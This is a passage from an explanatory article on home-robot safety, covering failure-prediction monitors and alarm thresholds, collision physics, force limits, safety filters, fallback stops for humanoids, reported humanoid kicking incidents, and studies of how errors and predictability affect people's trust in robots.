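An accurate monitor is useless if its alarm comes too late to prevent the failure, for example as a dropped cup hits the floor. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore marked when each failure became apparent, or when a person would have taken over, and counted a failure as caught only if the alarm came by then. For each monitor, they averaged the share of failures caught over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of attempts would score 20%.

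The VLA-TuG probe trains only on the part of a failed attempt before things go wrong. It scored 68% on simulated tasks it had trained on. When the robot had to use a skill missing from the training data, such as pushing a button, VLA-TuG scored 39%, SAFE 30% and STAC 22%. On a real robot doing an unfamiliar task, VLA-TuG scored 26% and SAFE 25%, barely better than chance.

The real-robot test covered only eight tasks, so its numbers are rough, but it is probably closer than the simulations to what happens when a household gives its robot a new chore. Current monitors seem fairly good at recognising that an attempt has failed and much worse at predicting that it will. Recognition is still useful because a robot that has knocked over a cup can stop before it pours the coffee.

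### Setting the alarm threshold

Every monitor needs a threshold low enough to detect failures but high enough that the robot doesn't keep stopping unnecessarily. Researchers usually set it by conformal calibration, which relies on counting rather than on assumptions about what the monitor's scores mean.

Suppose the robot has completed 99 tasks successfully. For each one, take the highest risk score the monitor gave at any moment, and sort these 99 peaks from lowest to highest. Set the threshold at the 95th-lowest. Now the robot completes one more task successfully, under the same conditions. Its peak is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the full set of 100, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top five. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%. More generally, with $n$ successful runs and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the peak with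 rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Agia proves a guarantee of this kind for STAC, and Park and colleagues use a version in which the threshold varies over the course of the task.

The guaranteed 5% is only an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the robot might have produced, and about one set in ten gives a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 8%. Small sets can't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. Agia calibrated the chair-pushing monitor on ten runs, and the lowest rate that ten runs can guarantee is one in 11, or about 9%.

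The calculation also uses only successful runs, so it doesn't measure how many failures the monitor will catch. A monitor that gave random scores would pass the same test. Podolinsky and colleagues fix this by requiring the threshold to meet two targets, one for false alarms and one for failures caught in time. When no threshold meets both, their method returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of their 14 experiments, depending on the targets. A manufacturer may find this inconvenient, but it is better than selling a monitor that can't meet the targets.

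### When the home differs from the calibration runs

The counting argument works only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Suppose a manufacturer calibrates a monitor in a bright test kitchen and a family uses the robot in a dim one. The policy still succeeds, but the unfamiliar images raise all the risk scores a little. If the old threshold now falls at the 70th-lowest of 100 peak scores instead of the 95th, false alarms rise from 5% to 30%, and nothing in the monitor's output shows that the guarantee no longer holds.

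Podolinsky and colleagues found that on unfamiliar tasks, the type of threshold STAC uses usually missed its false-alarm target, meeting it in at most 21% of experiments. Their own thresholds met the target in 40% to 86% of the experiments where their method returned one. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 14 experiments, but the gap is large.

SAFECAST, which Rajaprakash and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to include the differences in the calibration. The researchers add distracting objects or clutter to the scene, reword the instruction, or do both, then have the robot attempt the task again. They use these extra runs to train the probe and set the threshold. In the dim-kitchen example, this would mean including some runs in dim kitchens so that the threshold allows for the higher scores.

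SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings tested, but its results on real robots were weak. Rajaprakash and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, and averaged it over a range of thresholds. With π0 on a real arm, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, while a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. F1 favors constant alarms here because it gives no credit for staying silent during successful runs, and about 58% of the test runs failed. Even so, a monitor that scores below a constant alarm is not ready for use. With another version of the model, π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81 and the constant alarm 0.77.

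SAFECAST also depends on developers foreseeing how homes will differ from the laboratory. Adding every kind of change they could think of generally worked worse than adding only distracting objects and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee.

Shift can also stop failed runs from scoring higher than successful ones, which is a deeper problem than a misplaced threshold because no threshold will then separate them. Jadhav and colleagues studied 434 recorded runs of four models on real robot arms, in which the task or the policy version changed without notice. Software updates can change a home robot in the same way. After the change, the old monitor scored a failed run higher than a successful one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

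Their remedy is to let the monitor keep learning. After each job, it receives a report of success or failure and adjusts the last layer of its network. This raised the figure to 66%. The updated monitor was no better than the fixed one in the first ten runs after a change, but clearly better in runs 21 to 30 (71% against 51%). Before any change, it did slightly worse than the fixed monitor. The researchers tested the monitor on replayed recordings, not on a live robot. In a home, it would also need a resident or some other reliable source to report how each job went.

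### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that works as intended can raise mostly false alarms, simply because a good robot seldom fails. Suppose the robot fails at 2% of its jobs, and the monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successes. In 1,000 jobs there are 20 failures, of which the monitor catches 18. There are also 980 successes, and it raises an alarm on 49 of them. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are real. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which is Bayes' rule:

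$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.02\times0.90}{0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.05}\approx 0.27$$

Here $p$ is the share of jobs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures that the monitor catches, and $f$ is the share of successful jobs that trigger a false alarm.

If the same monitor watched a robot that failed at 40% of its jobs, 92% of its alarms would be real. The policies in research papers fail often, so laboratory results make alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in a home with a robot that rarely fails. As the robot improves, a smaller share of alarms are real, unless the monitor improves too. The monitor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 1.8%, while still catching 90% of failures, for half its alarms to be real at a 2% failure rate.

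A household that gives its robot 20 jobs a day would get about one false alarm a day and one real alarm roughly every three days. The robot would also fail without warning twice every 50 days.

### What a warning should trigger

The right response depends on what is going wrong. Agia points out that a robot moving erratically needs a reaction within moments because it may hit something, whereas a stalled robot can wait. An alarm about erratic movement should therefore make the robot slow down or stop by itself, though how it can stop without causing harm depends on its physical design. If the alarm is about lack of progress, there is time to try again or ask somebody.

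VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a bad placement, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three most likely kinds. In one demonstration, the probe raised an alarm before a gripper missed a toy mushroom. The system paused the policy, nudged the gripper towards the mushroom and resumed the policy, and the grasp succeeded. The researchers present this as an illustration and did not measure how often such corrections work. Retries need a limit because Seligmann and colleagues saw policies repeat a failed action endlessly.

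The robot can also ask a person, which makes sense when an alarm concerns something only the resident knows, such as which of two cups is hers. But a resident may not give a useful answer to "Shall I carry on?", because people are poor at predicting whether a robot will succeed, even when they know its real success rate, as the experiment by Sheidlower and colleagues found. "I may not have a firm grip on this glass" is better, because the resident can look at the glass or take it.

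A robot deciding whether to ask for help should consider how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is. If 27% of alarms are real, interrupting someone is worthwhile only when the failure would be more than about 3.7 times as bad as the interruption. Failure with a pan of hot oil easily meets that condition, but failure with a sock does not, so the robot should have a lower alarm threshold for the pan than for the sock.

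Frequent alarms use up the time that the robot was supposed to save. Suppose that answering an alarm takes two minutes and that each failure prevented saves ten minutes of cleaning up. Over 1,000 jobs, the 67 alarms take 134 minutes and save at most 180. If the monitor raised false alarms on 8% of successes instead of 5%, the household would lose time overall. People may also stop responding. After three false alarms, someone has good reason to ignore the fourth, even if it is a real warning about the stove.

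Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn that although fewer human interventions may save money, withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished. Kim and colleagues say that methods for intervening when a robot is uncertain are immature. Jadhav and colleagues point out that when a robot stops at an alarm, nobody finds out whether it would have failed, so the monitor can't learn from that job. For harmless chores, it may be better to let the robot continue after some alarms and see whether it fails.

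Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that the robot react to every warning in the same recognisable way, which would let residents learn what a pause means. But a sudden stop can also surprise people, such as someone walking close behind the robot in a hallway, and most stops would follow false alarms.

Seligmann and colleagues say that their warning system cannot be the only protection for people near a robot, and this is true of any such system. It is likely to miss some failures in which the robot moves smoothly and consistently towards the wrong thing, and a person watching would also have little reason to step back.

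## Limiting harm when prediction fails

If a monitor misses a mistake and the person nearby doesn't anticipate it, the robot may run into them. Designers can make such a collision less harmful by building the robot light and soft and limiting its speed and force. They can make it less likely by having the robot keep its distance, adding a safety filter, and giving the robot something safe to do when it can't continue. A soft body protects people even if every sensor has failed, but keeping a distance works only if the robot has detected them.

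### Light and soft bodies

A moving robot carries kinetic energy

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

where $m$ is its mass and $v$ its speed. A 30 kg robot moving at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace, carries about 29 joules. A 3 kg bag of potatoes has the same energy after falling one metre. Halving the robot's weight halves the energy, but halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

The effect of a collision depends partly on whether the person is free to move. If the robot hits a 15 kg toddler in the middle of a room and the two then move together, about 10 joules go into compressing the child and the robot's padding, and the child is suddenly moving at 0.9 metres per second. With a 75 kg adult, about 21 joules would go into compression, but the adult would move at only 0.4 metres per second, so the toddler is more likely to fall over. If the toddler is standing against a wall, all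 29 joules of the robot's kinetic energy go into compression.

Padding reduces the force of a collision by making the robot stop over a longer distance. The average force is the energy divided by that distance, so absorbing 29 joules over one centimetre produces about 2,900 newtons, while five centimetres of foam reduces this to about 590. The pressure also depends on the robot's shape. A force of 590 newtons spread over 100 square centimetres, roughly the area of a hand, produces a pressure of about 6 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on a corner with an area of one square centimetre produces 100 times that pressure.

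An airbag is an extreme form of padding. MIT Technology Review's *How can you stop robots from injuring workers* describes a video from DLR, a German research centre, in which a robot arm with an airbag hits someone in the face at two metres per second without injuring them. The airbag can deflate when the arm has delicate work to do and inflate when a person comes close, but used this way, it protects people only if the robot detects them.

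Most humanoids are neither light nor soft. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, which drew on data about more than 160 models. The average weight was 66 kilograms, which means about 65 joules of kinetic energy at walking pace. Only the robots from the companies 1X and Clone were not covered in hard metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

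Softness also has limits, because a flexible robot can store energy like a spring and release it into whoever it touches, as Pagliarani and colleagues point out. Padding doesn't make a heavy robot lighter, either. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) describes a wheeled robot weighing about 136 kilograms that reportedly knocked down a 16-month-old and ran over him. Foam might have softened the first impact, but the child would still have been under the robot's weight.

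### Limits on force and speed

Industrial standards set separate limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body, because a push that does no harm to a thigh could injure a throat. According to Pagliarani and colleagues, researchers usually use controlled impacts or slow pressing on the body to estimate what people can tolerate. The resulting limits apply to blunt contact under the test conditions, so clamping, sharp tools and heat need their own limits.

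To show how close a robot is to a limit, Pagliarani and colleagues define a margin

$$\rho_F=1-\frac{F_c}{F_c^{\max}}$$

where $F_c$ is the contact force and $F_c^{\max}$ is the most force allowed in that situation. If the limit is 150 newtons (a figure chosen for illustration), a push of 90 newtons leaves a margin of 0.4 and a push of 180 newtons gives −0.2, a violation. The robot has to predict the force before it acts, and the prediction may be wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want it to use a pessimistic estimate, such as a margin that the real one falls below in at most 5% of tests. If even this estimate is positive, the robot may go ahead. Otherwise it should choose another action or use its fallback.

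A force limit also implies a speed limit. If skin and padding together behave like a spring of stiffness $k$, the force peaks when the spring has absorbed all the energy, so the highest permissible speed is

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_c^{\max}}{\sqrt{mk}}$$

Suppose that the limit is again 150 newtons and that the spring compresses by one millimetre for every 25 newtons. A forearm that hits with an effective mass of 3 kg may move at up to 0.55 metres per second. A 30 kg robot that could trap someone against a wall may move at up to only 0.17 metres per second, and would need about 12 seconds to cover two metres. Few people would buy a robot that always moved so slowly, so designers have good reason to let it go faster when nobody is near.

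Limits meant for adult workers may be too high for others in a home. A robot's hand one metre above the floor would hit an adult around the waist, but a four-year-old in the face. A load that only bruises a warehouse worker may break an old person's wrist. In the formula above, halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed. Pagliarani and colleagues say that contact near a premature baby's head or airway would require evidence specific to such babies. That evidence will have to be indirect, because it would be unethical to test injury limits on babies. Until it exists, a manufacturer should probably set the limits for the frailest person likely to be in the house, unless the robot can reliably identify who is in front of it.

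### Keeping enough distance to stop

A robot that notices someone in its path keeps moving while it reacts, and then while it brakes. The distance it needs is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $t$ is its reaction time and $a$ its deceleration. At 1.4 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.28 metres before it brakes and 0.49 metres while braking, or 0.77 metres in all. At half the speed it needs only 0.26 metres.

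Stronger brakes don't always help, because a tall robot can tip over if it brakes too hard. If its centre of mass is 80 centimetres above the floor and 20 centimetres behind the front wheels, it starts to tip forward when it brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared.

These distances are for a person who stands still. The robot takes 0.9 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers another 1.26 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking when they are about two metres apart. If a toddler steps out from behind a sofa half a metre ahead and stops, the robot will hit the child at about 1 metre per second, but braking will have reduced its energy from 29 joules to 16.

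Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, turn distance and speed into a safety score between 0 and 1. For a robot and a person who are approaching each other, and leaving out an exponent that adjusts the score to how safe people feel, it is

$$\frac{d-\left(\frac{v^2}{2A}+D_{\min}\right)}{D_{\max}-D_{\min}}$$

where $d$ is now the distance between them, $v$ the speed at which they approach and $A$ the robot's strongest braking. $D_{\min}$ is the closest distance allowed, for example 0.46 metres, and $D_{\max}$ is a distance that counts as fully safe, for example 3.7 metres. With a robot two metres away, approaching at 1.4 metres per second and able to brake at 2 metres per second squared, the score is 0.32. The formula has no term for reaction time, though, and adding 0.2 seconds would lower the score to 0.24. It also treats the whole approach speed as something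 the robot's brakes can remove, but they can't slow down the person.

A simpler approach is to fix a distance in advance. Prather and Keller describe a technical report on robots in public places that uses a "shy distance", the minimum distance a robot should try to keep from bystanders who are "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected, and untrained". Most guests in a home fit that description, but a robot can't keep such a distance from them in a narrow hallway.

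### The humanoid that kicked a boy

On June 1, 2026, a humanoid performing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a G1 from the Chinese company Unitree. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed, but she criticised the staff for responding slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. (This is probably the kick that Ulanoff described, although Ulanoff has it landing on the chest.)

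Nobody has established exactly why a humanoid robot kicked a boy, according to the AI Incident Database. His parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not acting autonomously, the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español reported in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). If they are right, the case provides little evidence about how autonomous robots behave.

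The lack of separation is better documented. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), reports that there was no rigid barrier and that many children were watching from close by. The robot was giving a martial-arts show, so the kick was probably part of the act. The robot may have moved exactly as its operators intended while a child was standing in the path of the kick.

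The same article describes two similar accidents. In November 2025, a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned route at a shopping centre in Chengdu, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly person. The Chengdu accident was apparently caused by a malfunction rather than an operator's mistake, but a solid barrier would probably have prevented both injuries, as well as the one in Urumqi.

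A home robot has to work without a barrier between it and people, so its own software has to stop it from swinging an arm or leg quickly when someone is within reach, even if a person commands the movement by remote control.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each command from the policy or operator and changes any that would break a safety limit. Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures how far the robot is from breaking the limit. The filter restricts how fast this distance may shrink.

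Suppose a robot must stay at least $d_{\min}=0.5$ metres from a person. The barrier function is the spare distance, $h=d-d_{\min}$, and the filter enforces

$$\dot{h}\ge-\gamma h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the spare distance changes and $\gamma$ is a number that the designer chooses. Since the spare distance shrinks at the speed $v$ with which robot and person approach each other, the rule amounts to a speed limit:

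$$v\le\gamma\,(d-d_{\min})$$

With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, a robot 1.5 metres away has one metre to spare and may approach at up to 1 metre per second. The filter reduces a commanded speed of 1.4 metres per second to 1, but leaves a command of 0.8 unchanged.

The speed limit falls as the robot gets closer to the person. At one metre it may approach at 0.5 metres per second, and at 60 centimetres at only 0.1. A robot that always goes as fast as the rule allows uses up 63% of its remaining spare distance every second, so one metre of spare distance shrinks to 37 centimetres after one second, 14 after two and 5 after three, but never to zero. This guarantee makes such filters attractive, and it holds whatever the policy commands, even if the policy is a neural network that nobody fully understands.

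However, the guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The robot must know where the person is. If it overestimates the distance by 20 centimetres, it may come within 30 centimetres of her instead of 50. If it hasn't detected her at all, the filter has no distance to work with.
- The person must not approach too fast. If she walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second when it is one metre away, the robot has to back off at 0.9 metres per second to obey the rule. With a fridge behind it, it can't.
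- The robot must be able to slow down as fast as the rule requires, which is $\gamma v$ when the person stands still. At 1 metre per second with $\gamma=1$, this is 1 metre per second squared, well within the braking assumed above.

A designer can partly allow for errors of this kind, for example by adding 20 centimetres to the minimum distance. Pagliarani and colleagues add that the filter must calculate fast enough to keep up with events. They also want designers to specify what the robot will do when an assumption fails, because the proof then no longer guarantees safety.

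A distance rule also needs an exception for handovers. The robot's base might keep following the distance rule while its arm follows a limit on force, and the filter has to switch the arm to the force limit when a handover begins.

### Filters that act too late or too early

The choice of $\gamma$ determines how abrupt the robot's movements look. The table gives results for a robot that approaches a stationary person at up to 1.4 metres per second and must stay half a metre away. The last column assumes that the robot can brake as hard as the rule requires.

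| $\gamma$ (per second) | Distance at which it starts to slow | Braking required at that point | Time to get from 1.5 m to 0.6 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5 m | 0.3 m/s² | 11.5 s |
| 1 | 1.9 m | 1.4 m/s² | 2.3 s |
| 4 | 0.85 m | 5.6 m/s² | 0.8 s |

With $\gamma=4$, the robot drives at full speed until it is very close to the person and then brakes as hard as it can. If it can decelerate at only 2 metres per second squared and takes 0.2 seconds to react, it stops 8 centimetres from her instead of 50. Even if it braked perfectly, she would see a machine rush at her and stop suddenly, and she might jump back into the stove.

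With $\gamma=0.2$, the robot won't startle anyone, but it slows down whenever someone is on the other side of a large room. It takes 11.5 seconds to cover the last 90 centimetres. In a busy kitchen, where people keep moving in and out of its way, it might get little done.

The intermediate setting is better for both predictability and safety. A robot that slows steadily as it approaches is easy to predict, and a household can learn the pattern.

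Even a well-tuned safety filter can't make up for a policy that repeatedly directs the robot where it shouldn't go. Suppose the policy sends the robot through the spot where someone is chopping onions. The filter holds the robot back, the person shifts her weight, the robot edges forward, and the filter stops it again. She sees the robot starting and stopping behind her and can't tell where it is going. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that safety should shape the policy from the start, because a filter that acts only at the limit may intervene abruptly, reduce performance or find no safe command. If the policy plans a path around the person, the filter rarely has to intervene.

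They also want tests to check whether a robot becomes less cautious when it has less reason for caution. A robot that slows down for a coat on a chair is behaving sensibly if the coat might be a person, but it should speed up again once it can see that the object is a coat.

### Why cutting the power can make a humanoid dangerous

If limits and filters fail, the robot needs a fallback behaviour. For a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, cutting the power and locking the joints usually works. A wheeled robot with a wide base can generally stop too, but stopping isn't always enough. If it has pinned someone's foot, it should back away, and if it has closed its gripper on a finger, it should let go. Touch sensors can help it choose a response. Pagliarani and colleagues cite research on using them to distinguish intended contact from a collision.

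Cutting the power to a walking humanoid also disables the motors that keep it balanced. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that this can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If the centre of mass of a 66 kg humanoid drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 520 joules, eight times the robot's kinetic energy at walking pace. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person.

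Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem, because engineers must generally assume that a locked pose is unstable, according to Prather and Keller. Yet China's standard for humanoids, as described by Robotics and Automation News (2026), requires a robot that loses its control connection or meets an unfamiliar situation to default to a safe state, such as freezing in place or slowly lowering its arms. People can easily anticipate both responses, but a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride will probably fall over.

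Engineers distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, from a category 1 stop, which cuts it only after bringing the machine to a controlled halt. Digit, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics makes for warehouses and factories, has a category 1 stop. Its motors keep power until it can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

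Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that the company had added a safety controller outside its robot, Digit, but that the robot would fall if communication between them broke down. The company therefore put a separate safety computer on board, which can intervene when the main software makes a bad decision. Even with this computer and the controlled stop, Agility kept Digit behind barriers.

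A robot that has to balance can make a controlled stop only if its motors, sensors and balancing software still work, and one of these may be what has failed. The robot can also hurt someone while keeping itself upright, for instance by stepping on a child's hand. As of 2025, according to Prather and Keller, there was no standard way to test how well a humanoid recovers its balance.

### The robot that drops to its knees

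Agility's newest model, Digit 5 (unveiled in September 2026), has a more elaborate fallback. When its sensors detect a person nearby, it can move out of the way, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. It also uses sounds and lights or other visual signals to alert people when it is about to move, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026). Agility designed it to work near people without barriers, which earlier Digits could not do.

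Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, so the robot is harder to tip over and falls a shorter distance if it does tip. People can also see that a kneeling robot isn't about to walk into them, whereas one that is standing still might set off again. But the robot drops to its knees quickly and close to somebody. A person who has never seen this may think the robot is collapsing, and the movement could hurt a toddler or a cat at the robot's feet.

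Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said that the robot's response depends on what sort of human presence it detects. This probably avoids needless kneeling, but a person in the robot's path may not know whether it will step aside, stop or kneel. A trained warehouse worker can learn when to expect each response, but for visitors to a home, the simple, recognisable fallback that Pagliarani and colleagues recommend might be better, even if it interrupts the robot's work more often.

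A video of one successful stop doesn't show how often the robot fails to notice someone, or how long it takes to kneel while carrying a load, which can weigh up to about 23 kilograms. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are still less predictable and riskier around people than similar robots on wheels. Agility wants to work in industry before it enters homes, which it says will require much more advanced safety technology and much more evidence that the technology works. A robot that kneels whenever someone comes round a corner might lose a few minutes per shift in a warehouse, but it could spend much of the afternoon kneeling in a small flat with two children.

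## How predictability affects trust and social interaction

A robot that drops to its knees whenever someone comes round a corner may never hurt anyone, but its owner still has to decide whether to trust it with tasks such as carrying soup. Trust also seems to affect whether people want a robot at all. Fischer, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Astro, I'm Home!*, analysed the answers of 198 people who had watched a video of Amazon's robot Astro in a home. Trust and ease of use were among the best predictors of whether viewers intended to use it. The survey had no questions about predictability, so it can't show whether predictable behaviour earns trust.

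### Two accounts of trust

*Trust in Close Relationships* (Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, 1985) described how trust grows between partners. It begins with predictability, when one partner behaves consistently enough for the other to know what to expect. Dependability follows, when a person looks beyond individual acts and concludes that the partner has a reliable character. The last stage is faith, which is confidence about situations the couple has never faced. Bonnie Muir applied this account to machines. The owner of a home robot might first learn that it always brings her cup to the left side of the sofa, then conclude that it handles crockery well, and finally let it wash her grandmother's teapot while she is out.

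This account bases trust on predictability, but it does not easily explain an owner's initial trust in a new robot. She has to rely on the robot before it has a track record, so her trust must first come from something else, such as advertising, a friend's recommendation or the robot's friendly face.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that people's trust in a machine should match what it can do. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, write that people who trust a robot too much rely on it for things it can't do, while those who trust it too little don't use it even when it would be useful.

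The difference between the accounts matters when a robot makes good coffee but burns the toast every morning. Rempel and colleagues treat its consistency as the start of trust, though burning the toast won't develop that trust further. Lee and See treat the consistency as information about what the robot does well and badly, which should lead the family to trust it with the coffee but not the toast. On their account, making a robot more predictable can rightly lower people's trust in it.

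### How bad an error is and when it happens

Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, asked 50 people to rate 20 imaginary mistakes by a home robot from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Putting a phone in the toaster to charge it scored 6.18, telling a visitor the owner's private information scored 6.12, and setting a drink down on the wrong side of the table scored 2.56. People's ratings of severity are a poor guide to physical danger. Bringing a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol could poison someone, but it scored 5.28, less than forgetting to remind the owner about a job interview (5.60).

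The researchers then recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of the 154 who had paid enough attention. Each participant worked through an illustrated story about living with a robot called Jace, which carried out ten tasks. In one version, Jace made no mistakes. In the other four, it made mistakes on the first three tasks and the last three, and each set of mistakes was either small or big. A fire then broke out in the kitchen. Participants could leave it to Jace, fight it together with Jace, deal with it themselves, or get out with Jace and call the fire brigade.

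Their choices differed significantly between versions. Most people who had seen big mistakes at both the beginning and the end refused to trust Jace with the fire, which was the clearest result. People who had seen only small mistakes mostly chose to fight it together. Slightly more people trusted Jace when the big mistakes came last than when they came first, but this difference was not significant.

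The experiment is good evidence that severe errors reduce trust, at least in an imagined robot. It is weaker evidence about predictability, because putting a phone in the toaster is both more dangerous and more surprising than misplacing a drink. Rossi and colleagues also cite Muir and Moray's claim that many small errors harm people's view of a machine more, and for longer, than one big error. The experiment can't test this because every faulty version of the story contained six errors.

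Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Evaluating people’s perceptions of trust in a robot*, studied the timing of errors again with a real robot in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House. Six people each visited twice a week for three weeks. On either the first or the last day, the robot, a Care-O-bot 4, appeared to make two serious errors, revealing personal information to a visitor and leaving the gas on. On the last day, the researchers used a red light and a siren to fake a fire in the garage.

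None of the three people who had seen the errors on the first day wanted the robot to tackle the fire, even after five days without a serious mistake. Of the three who had seen the errors on the last day, two left the fire to the robot and one chose to fight it together with the robot. This suggests that first impressions last, but the six choices would split this neatly about one time in ten even if timing made no difference. Participants who preferred to call the fire brigade rated the robot's reliability higher (6.17 out of 7) than those who trusted it with the fire (4.17), so people can evidently think a robot reliable and still not want it to fight a fire.

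### Odd behaviour and feeling safe

Perceived safety, or how safe a person feels near a robot, may respond differently from trust. In *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021), 27 people aged 20 to 37 played a quiz game with Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. The game had five phases of three to four minutes, and participants filled in questionnaires after each.

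In the unpredictable phase, Pepper announced an error and shut down for 30 seconds. It then restarted, rolled towards the participant while sounding an alarm, stopped about 60 centimetres away, opened and closed its hands twice, and asked the next question as if nothing had happened. Later it turned its head for no reason. In other phases it made belittling remarks, or came close and demanded answers to sums every 1.5 seconds. In the malfunction phase it stopped responding and marked correct answers as wrong.

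| Phase | Comfort (1–7) | Perceived safety (1–5) | Sense of control (1–8) | Trust (0–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | 5.02 | 3.70 | 5.30 | 85.6 |
| Unpredictable behaviour | 4.55 | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74.0 |
| Belittling remarks | 3.99 | 3.34 | 4.25 | 69.8 |
| Demanding answers | 3.56 | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68.0 |
| Malfunction | 3.41 | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43.0 |

In Akalin and colleagues' study, trust ratings fell significantly when the robot briefly behaved unpredictably, but ratings of comfort, perceived safety and control did not. The paper's introduction, however, states that the behaviour influenced none of these ratings. Part of the drop in trust may only show that people had noticed the behaviour, because the trust questionnaire asks how much of the time the robot will be predictable, act consistently and malfunction.

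Trust in the robot Pepper fell nearly four times as much when it malfunctioned during the quiz as when it rolled up to participants with an alarm sounding. Participants seem to have cared more about whether the robot did its job than about whether they could anticipate its behavior, as long as the surprise did no harm. However, the participants were seated young adults. The same approach might frighten someone using a walking frame and could make them fall.

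Participants who felt safer also tended to feel more comfortable (a correlation of 0.78), more in control (0.72) and more trusting (0.67). These figures overstate the connection, because the questionnaire on perceived safety includes questions about comfort, control and whether the robot seemed reliable. People prone to anxiety and other negative emotions felt less safe and much less in control. This result is more useful for designers, because it suggests that a robot most of a family finds harmless may still distress one member.

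### Trust in a robot's work and in its motives

A person may trust a robot to do its job well without trusting it to be honest. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured both kinds of trust in their experiment with pictures of a robot heading to a charging station. Each of the 322 participants saw one of eight versions, which differed in whether the robot's behaviour was predictable, whether it was legible, and whether the robot explained it. All three affected people's trust in the robot's performance and their willingness to accept the robot. Legibility and explanations also affected moral trust, which concerns qualities such as sincerity, but predictability had no significant effect on it.

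This makes sense because a robot can be predictable without being honest. For example, it could send its maker a video of the living room at nine every evening. An explanation at least provides a stated motive. Still, one significant result and one non-significant result don't prove that the two effects differ, and a picture of a robot looking for a socket gives people little basis for a moral judgement.

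### Robots that fail consistently or in different ways

People can learn to expect a fault that always takes the same form, so it might do less damage to trust than a series of different ones. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested this with 54 people, mostly students and university staff, none of whom had worked with robots. Each completed six tangram puzzles with TIAGo, a one-armed robot, by taking turns to place flat shapes on a printed outline. The robot worked properly in puzzles 1, 3 and 5 and failed on purpose in puzzles 2, 4 and 6. It had three ways of failing:

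- In a freezing failure, it held a piece still for 15 seconds before placing it.
- In a planning failure, it put a small triangle where the parallelogram belonged.
- In a grasping failure, it didn't close its gripper fully, and then went through the motions of placing a piece it had not picked up.

The robot failed in the same way all three times for 18 participants and in a different way each time for the other 36.

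The researchers also varied how the robot responded to its failures. After one failure, it carried on without acknowledging the problem. After another, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong, and asked the participant to fix any problem. After the remaining one, it named the fault, apologised, and corrected the mistake unless it had frozen. Every participant saw all three responses, but the order varied.

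The researchers measured trust by asking participants how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed, on a seven-point scale, and measured perceived intelligence on a five-point scale. Average trust fell from 6.66 before any failure to 5.69 after the first, and perceived intelligence fell from 4.67 to 4.19.

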